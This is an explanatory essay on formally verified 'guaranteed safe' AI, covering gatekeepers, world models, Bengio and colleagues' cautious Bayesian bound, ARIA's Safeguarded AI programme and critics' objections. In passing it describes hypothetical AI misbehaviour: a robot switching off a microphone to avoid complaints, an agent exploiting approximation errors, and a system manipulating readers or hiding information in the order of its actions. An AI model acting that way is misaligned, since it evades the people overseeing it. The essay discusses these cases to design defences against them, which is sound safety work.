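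Computer chips would then run only code that comes with a proof, and secure hardware in other devices would check a formal rule before each action. If a terrorist group tried to release an engineered virus, these checks would stop the data centre from running the group's design program, the DNA synthesis machine from starting, and the drones from taking off. A chip in the home robot could block the arm until it had checked a proof that taking this cup respects the owner's limit.

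The paper's subtitle calls this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI). The argument uses Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any statement true in all models of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful hostile AI may find.

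This is less compelling as a guide for engineers, who know only whether they have found a proof, not whether one exists. The shortest proof may require checking more states than anyone could list, so a system without a known proof may still be safe. A system may also be unsafe despite a proof if the proof covers only the chip's logic. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* notes that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the hardware.

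Tegmark and Omohundro also call for proofs that a probabilistic program carried out inference correctly on specified data, and that bad outcomes have probabilities below a given limit. Caesar, Eris and similar tools can do parts of this for short programs. Tegmark and Omohundro leave specifications to people, with help from AI, and suggest starting with requirements that are easy to state, such as that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. They also predicted that AI would soon take over much of the work of proving programs correct, and this has held up well for software such as xv6.

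### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers a wider family of proposals. Its 17 authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, as well as Halpern, Russell, Seshia and Tenenbaum, whose work on logic, verification and models of the mind came up earlier. In its framework, a world model predicts the effects of the AI system's output, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The guarantee is again a theorem of the form "if φ, then ψ", with the world model as φ.

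The verifier can check each output separately, so the AI system that proposes the outputs can be a huge network that nobody understands. A gatekeeper program between the network and the world would let through only the outputs that the verifier approves.

The paper ranks ways to build each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| World model (0–5) | Specification (0–7) | Verifier (0–10) |
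|---|---|---|
| 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect | 2: a standard set of tests |
| 3: probabilistic causal models that experts have fully audited | 4: a logical formula in which trained networks define some human concepts | 6: a search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | 6: comprehensive requirements that people have written out formally | 9: a proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
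| 5: no model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Strong guarantees require a verifier at level 8 or above, but a high level in one column cannot make up for a low level in another. Xie and colleagues' specification networks are at level 4. If such a network fails to recognise that someone wants a cup, even a proof at level 9 would not stop a robot from taking the cup.

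The paper calls probabilistic programs a promising formalism for world models. Engineers have used Scenic, a probabilistic programming language, to describe traffic scenes for self-driving cars. If a system is too complex to model by hand, a language model could write the program, as in Wong and colleagues' experiments. The resulting world model would be at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. According to the paper, predictive accuracy is likely to be one of the main difficulties.

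One of the paper's short examples is a household robot. Its specification requires that no harm come to people, but its world model lists only the layouts of homes, the tasks to be done and the constraints on the robot, not what people want or intend. Elsewhere, though, the paper says that many world models will have to include human behaviour.

### When nobody can agree on a probability

According to the paper, a model of human behaviour probably cannot be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an AGI. The paper suggests using a nondeterministic model instead, which contains a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then prove safety for every behaviour in the set. Uncertainty without agreed probabilities is called Knightian, after the economist Frank Knight.

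Suppose the robot takes a cup once it has stood untouched for ten minutes. The probability that someone who is about to use a cup leaves it that long is 0.0002 in tidy homes and 0.0016 in absent-minded ones. If the designer considers the two kinds of home equally likely, the average is 0.0009, which meets the owner's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the designer won't guess how likely each kind is, the proof has to hold for both. The robot exceeds the limit in absent-minded homes, so it would have to wait longer before taking a cup. The designer still has to rule out some behaviour, because if people may do anything, only a robot that never takes cups passes.

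### What 2 per cent of doubt does to a guarantee

However wide the set is, it may still leave out what people really do. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most b if the model is right, and the designer thinks the model is wrong with probability d. If the model is wrong, the proof guarantees nothing, so the worst case is certain harm. Overall,

P(harm) ≤ (1 − d) · b + d.

With b = 0.001 and d = 0.02, this is 0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02, or about 0.021. The robot meets the owner's limit within the model, but the overall guarantee is about 21 times weaker. Nearly all of the 0.021 comes from doubt about the model, and a proof that the robot never takes the wrong cup would only lower it to 0.02. To guarantee 0.001 overall with a proved bound of 0.0005, the designer would need to be about 99.95 per cent sure of the model.

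The figure of 0.021 is an upper bound across both cases, whether the model is right or wrong, so it doesn't mean the owner should expect to lose 21 cups in every 1,000 occasions. The robot takes at most about one wrong cup every fifty days if the model is right, but it might take the wrong cup every time if the model is wrong. A simple backup rule that keeps the failure rate at or below 5 per cent even when the model is wrong lowers the overall bound to about 0.002.

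*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a similar calculation for a series of steps. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that is provably safe for n steps within the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. At twenty steps a day, a year has 7,300 steps. Even if ε is 1 in 10,000, the guaranteed probability of safety is only 48 per cent for a year, compared with 99.8 per cent for a day. Supporters of the framework suggest verifying a system for short periods and renewing the guarantee. This only helps if somebody corrects the model between periods, because 365 daily guarantees of 99.8 per cent still combine to about 48 per cent for the year.

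### The most cautious plausible theory

A robot could consider many theories of its surroundings, rather than just one, and act only if every plausible theory predicts little harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove a bound for this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. The committee's average prediction of harm may be too low if the member who is right is in the minority. The highest prediction cannot be too low, but it may come from a member whose theory is absurd. The difficulty is deciding when a theory is implausible enough to ignore.

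The bound works as follows.

1. The designer lists the possible theories and gives each a prior probability. The list can be infinite, as long as the theories can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. It must contain the true theory, with a prior probability p above zero.
2. The robot updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. Misleading observations can lower the probability of the true theory, but with probability at least 1 − δ it never falls below δp, however long the robot runs.
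3. The robot ranks the theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. The combined probability is at most 1, so if α is smaller than δp, the robot keeps the true theory whenever the guarantee in step 2 holds.
4. For each action it considers, the robot finds the highest probability of harm that any of the remaining theories predicts. It rejects the action if this is above a chosen threshold.

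Step 2 holds because 1 divided by the true theory's probability does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare this number to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ times its starting value, buying the share and selling it at that point would make a profit on average.

So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the robot's estimate, at any time or for any action. The observations need not be independent, which matters because what a robot sees depends on what it has done. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations, in which the robot uses the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. This bound holds after enough observations, but the theorem does not specify how many.

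Suppose a designer lets the robot take a cup only if the chance that someone is about to use it is at most 0.001. This rule differs from the owner's but is easier to apply to a single action. Ana has left the kitchen, and her cup is on the table. Under one theory, she hardly ever returns to a cup, and the chance that she is about to use this one is 0.0002. Under the other, she often returns, and the chance is 0.5. After many observations, the first theory has a probability of 0.999 and the second 0.001.

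The average chance is 0.0007, so a robot that relied on averages would take the cup. For the guarantee, suppose each theory had a prior probability of at least 0.1 and the designer chose δ = 0.01. Then α must be below 0.001, say 0.0009. The second theory is still just plausible enough to keep, and because its prediction of 0.5 is far above the threshold, the robot leaves the cup alone.

Caution becomes a much bigger problem with a realistic number of theories. If each bit in a theory's description halves its prior probability, a true theory of 100 bits starts at about 8 × 10^−31. With δ = 0.01, α must then be below 8 × 10^−33, so a theory that predicts disaster would need almost no support to stay on the list. The designer also has to choose α without knowing p, because they don't know which theory is true.

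Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a payout exceeds a threshold, so the levers with the best average payouts are also the most dangerous. The payouts depend on a hidden list of ten yes-or-no values, and all 1,024 possible lists are equally likely at the start. Each of the 10,000 games lasted up to 25 pulls.

With α close to 0, the agent in this game rejected almost every lever, so it rarely died but won little. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected a lever and often died. Values in between did about as well as simple averaging, sometimes better and sometimes worse. For a δ of 5 per cent, the theorem requires α to be below 0.00005, which is at the overcautious end. The threshold also matters, because an agent that accepts a 10 per cent risk of death at every pull has a 0.93 probability of dying within 25 pulls.

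A small α does have one important advantage. Suppose the robot learns about harm only from the owner's complaints. It could then theorize that harm means taking a needed cup, or that harm means a recorded complaint. Both theories predict the same observations until the robot first prevents a complaint, for example by switching off the microphone. With a small enough α, the robot is likely to keep both theories. If switching off the microphone is harm under the true theory, the robot can avoid doing it even the first time.

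Exact Bayesian updating and the search for the most cautious plausible theory are both usually intractable. Bengio and colleagues propose training neural networks to approximate them, but warn that the agent might learn to exploit errors in the approximation. The bound must also include any probability that the true theory is missing from the list. If that probability is 2 per cent, δ is 1 per cent and the threshold is 0.1 per cent, the overall bound is about 3.1 per cent.

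### From gatekeepers to firewalls

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body, has tried since mid-2024 to put these ideas into practice through *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme that runs until the end of 2027. The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the original thesis of early 2024 aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. ARIA planned to fund languages and tools, give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the machine learning, and support applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

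ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme lists 22 projects for its theory teams, including one led by Staton. The teams' task was to write a single, dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural-network controllers and proof certificates. A certificate is an argument that a controller meets its specification in a given world model, written so that a computer can check it efficiently. The definition has to cover both how people and AI systems write in these languages and the mathematical meaning of what they write.

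The languages are meant to describe systems that mix discrete and continuous quantities, and to express both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. A designer could then give a probability where there are good data and a set of possibilities elsewhere. Ammann also wants specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Such specifications would suit the cup requirement, which involves the same comparison.

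In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought many of the abilities the programme needed would soon appear anyway, and that he would probably not have selected any team. ARIA put the £18 million into the tools instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall that would protect the internet connections of systems such as power grids, waterworks and air traffic control.

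ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The applications were meant to show a safer way to release AI than a general chatbot. According to ARIA, progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

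Her version of the thesis, from May 2026, starts instead from the problem that AI systems write software much faster than anyone can verify it. A call for proposals, open until 1 July 2026, sought teams to verify the most ambitious security-critical systems they could with current methods, and other teams to attack the results. There is already good evidence that this can work on a smaller scale. In HACMS, an earlier American programme, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

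The evidence for physical and social systems is much thinner. ARIA's main programme page describes only one project in detail, on pharmaceutical supply chains. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models and identified promising applications, and is now working with industrial partners. This is useful preparation, but not yet a guarantee for a working supply chain.

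Ammann still hopes to extend the methods to energy, medical devices and scientific models. She suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness in models of subjects with uncertain causes, such as epidemics.

### Has the problem only moved?

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates often claim too much. He helped develop Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests Python programs on randomly generated inputs.

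One of his objections is that even a small language model has billions of weights, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. This is right, but a gatekeeper needs a proof about each proposed action, not about the weights, and that proof can be short. It is easy to prove that a robot on its charging dock won't take any cups, but proving that it may safely take the blue cup requires a theory of what Ana will do.

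Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the world model itself, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality. In his words, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". He would rather ask directly what the dangers are and why they might or might not occur. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Supporters add that a model can be true without being precise, for example by guaranteeing only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees.

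Moving the problem from the AI system to the world model is worthwhile if the model is easier to inspect, as the half-page model behind NET-VISA is. But people can read an assumption in the model without noticing that it is false.

Like Seshia and colleagues, supporters also propose monitoring the running system and switching to a simpler controller if events do not match the model. In an online debate in early 2025, one sceptic called monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only relative to the model. A monitor can reduce the harm when the model is wrong, and such cases accounted for nearly all of the 0.021. It has to notice the mismatch in time, though, and in the kitchen the first sign may come too late, when Ana is already looking for her cup.

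Another critic argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to physical objects. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software of the Mars rover Perseverance fail. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, and by one estimate software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions. The critic also doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats in enough detail. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating a whole human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes.

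Supporters reply that the question can be narrower. They suggest checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires modelling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a safety test is allowed to be too strict. They also suggest that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the synthesis machine would only have to check the list. This second proposal seems feasible, but it is far more modest than the 2023 paper's requirement that AI produce only biochemical designs that are provably safe for humans. The board would still have to judge which sequences are safe, and the proof would cover only whether the machine follows the list.

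The critic also points out that a proof about a machine's design does not show that a particular machine was built to that design. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its secret keys if it detects tampering, so that it can no longer pass the checks. Somebody would still have to inspect how the machine was made. Ammann lists this as an open problem, because a regulator needs good reason to believe that a proof applies to the system under review.

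Finally, the critic expected AI to help with proofs, but not with models of the physical world until it was too late. The first prediction fits what has happened since, and the second is still open. Language models can already draft probabilistic programs for tug-of-war matches and canoe races, but these are much simpler than a model of human biology.

### Power grids and general agents

In much of the dispute, the two sides are discussing different kinds of system. One defender of the framework restricts it to areas that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She considers it unsuitable for chatbots because natural language is too open-ended. She also excludes problems that depend on what individual people do, unless there are so many people that their differences average out.

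A grid operator can benefit from such averaging. If each of a million households independently switches on a kettle in a given 15 minutes with probability 0.3, the total will almost certainly be within 1 per cent of 300,000. At half-time in a televised football match, many households switch on kettles together, so their choices are not independent and the model also needs the television schedule. The home robot cannot rely on averaging because it has to predict one kettle and one person, and by the defender's own account it is a poor candidate for a safety proof.

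It may be easier for the robot to keep its mistakes reversible. In one design that supporters recommend, an advanced controller runs the system while a verifier checks only that a simpler backup controller could still bring it back to safety from the next few steps. In the kitchen, the robot could put cups on a tray in plain view for an hour before washing them. The verifier would need to show only that Ana's cup will still be there if she comes back, without predicting whether she will. The owner would have to accept a weaker requirement, because the robot would still move cups that people want.

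Tegmark and Omohundro's claims go much further, to AGI that provably never lies, escapes or invents biological weapons. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives one reason to think that sufficiently good world models are possible: in the worst scenarios, an AI system reliably carries out complicated plans, which requires it to predict the world. The argument is incomplete because what the system uses to predict the world may be spread over billions of weights in a form that no person or verifier can use. The system could also succeed by adjusting its plans as events unfold, without accurately forecasting all of them in advance.

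A general agent might also manipulate the people who read its answers. One participant in the online debate asked how anyone could formally specify that an AI system must not exploit human psychology. Supporters propose limiting what the system can communicate. If the verifier requires proof that an answer is both correct and the only correct one, the system can only give that answer or refuse, so its choice conveys at most one bit of information. Most tasks allow far more choice. For example, a robot could clear eight cups in 40,320 different orders, enough to encode about 15 bits, so the specification would also have to fix the order. A system restricted in this way could answer well-defined mathematical questions, but not give advice or hold a conversation.

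Even a perfect gatekeeper protects people only from systems that have to go through it. Hatfield-Dodds points out that a user can turn a tool without goals into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answers. Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring proof-checking hardware worldwide, but ARIA changed course partly because powerful AI was becoming openly available and agreement on gatekeepers was becoming less likely. A verified firewall doesn't need such agreement, because it can protect a power station even from AI systems whose developers never proved anything about them.
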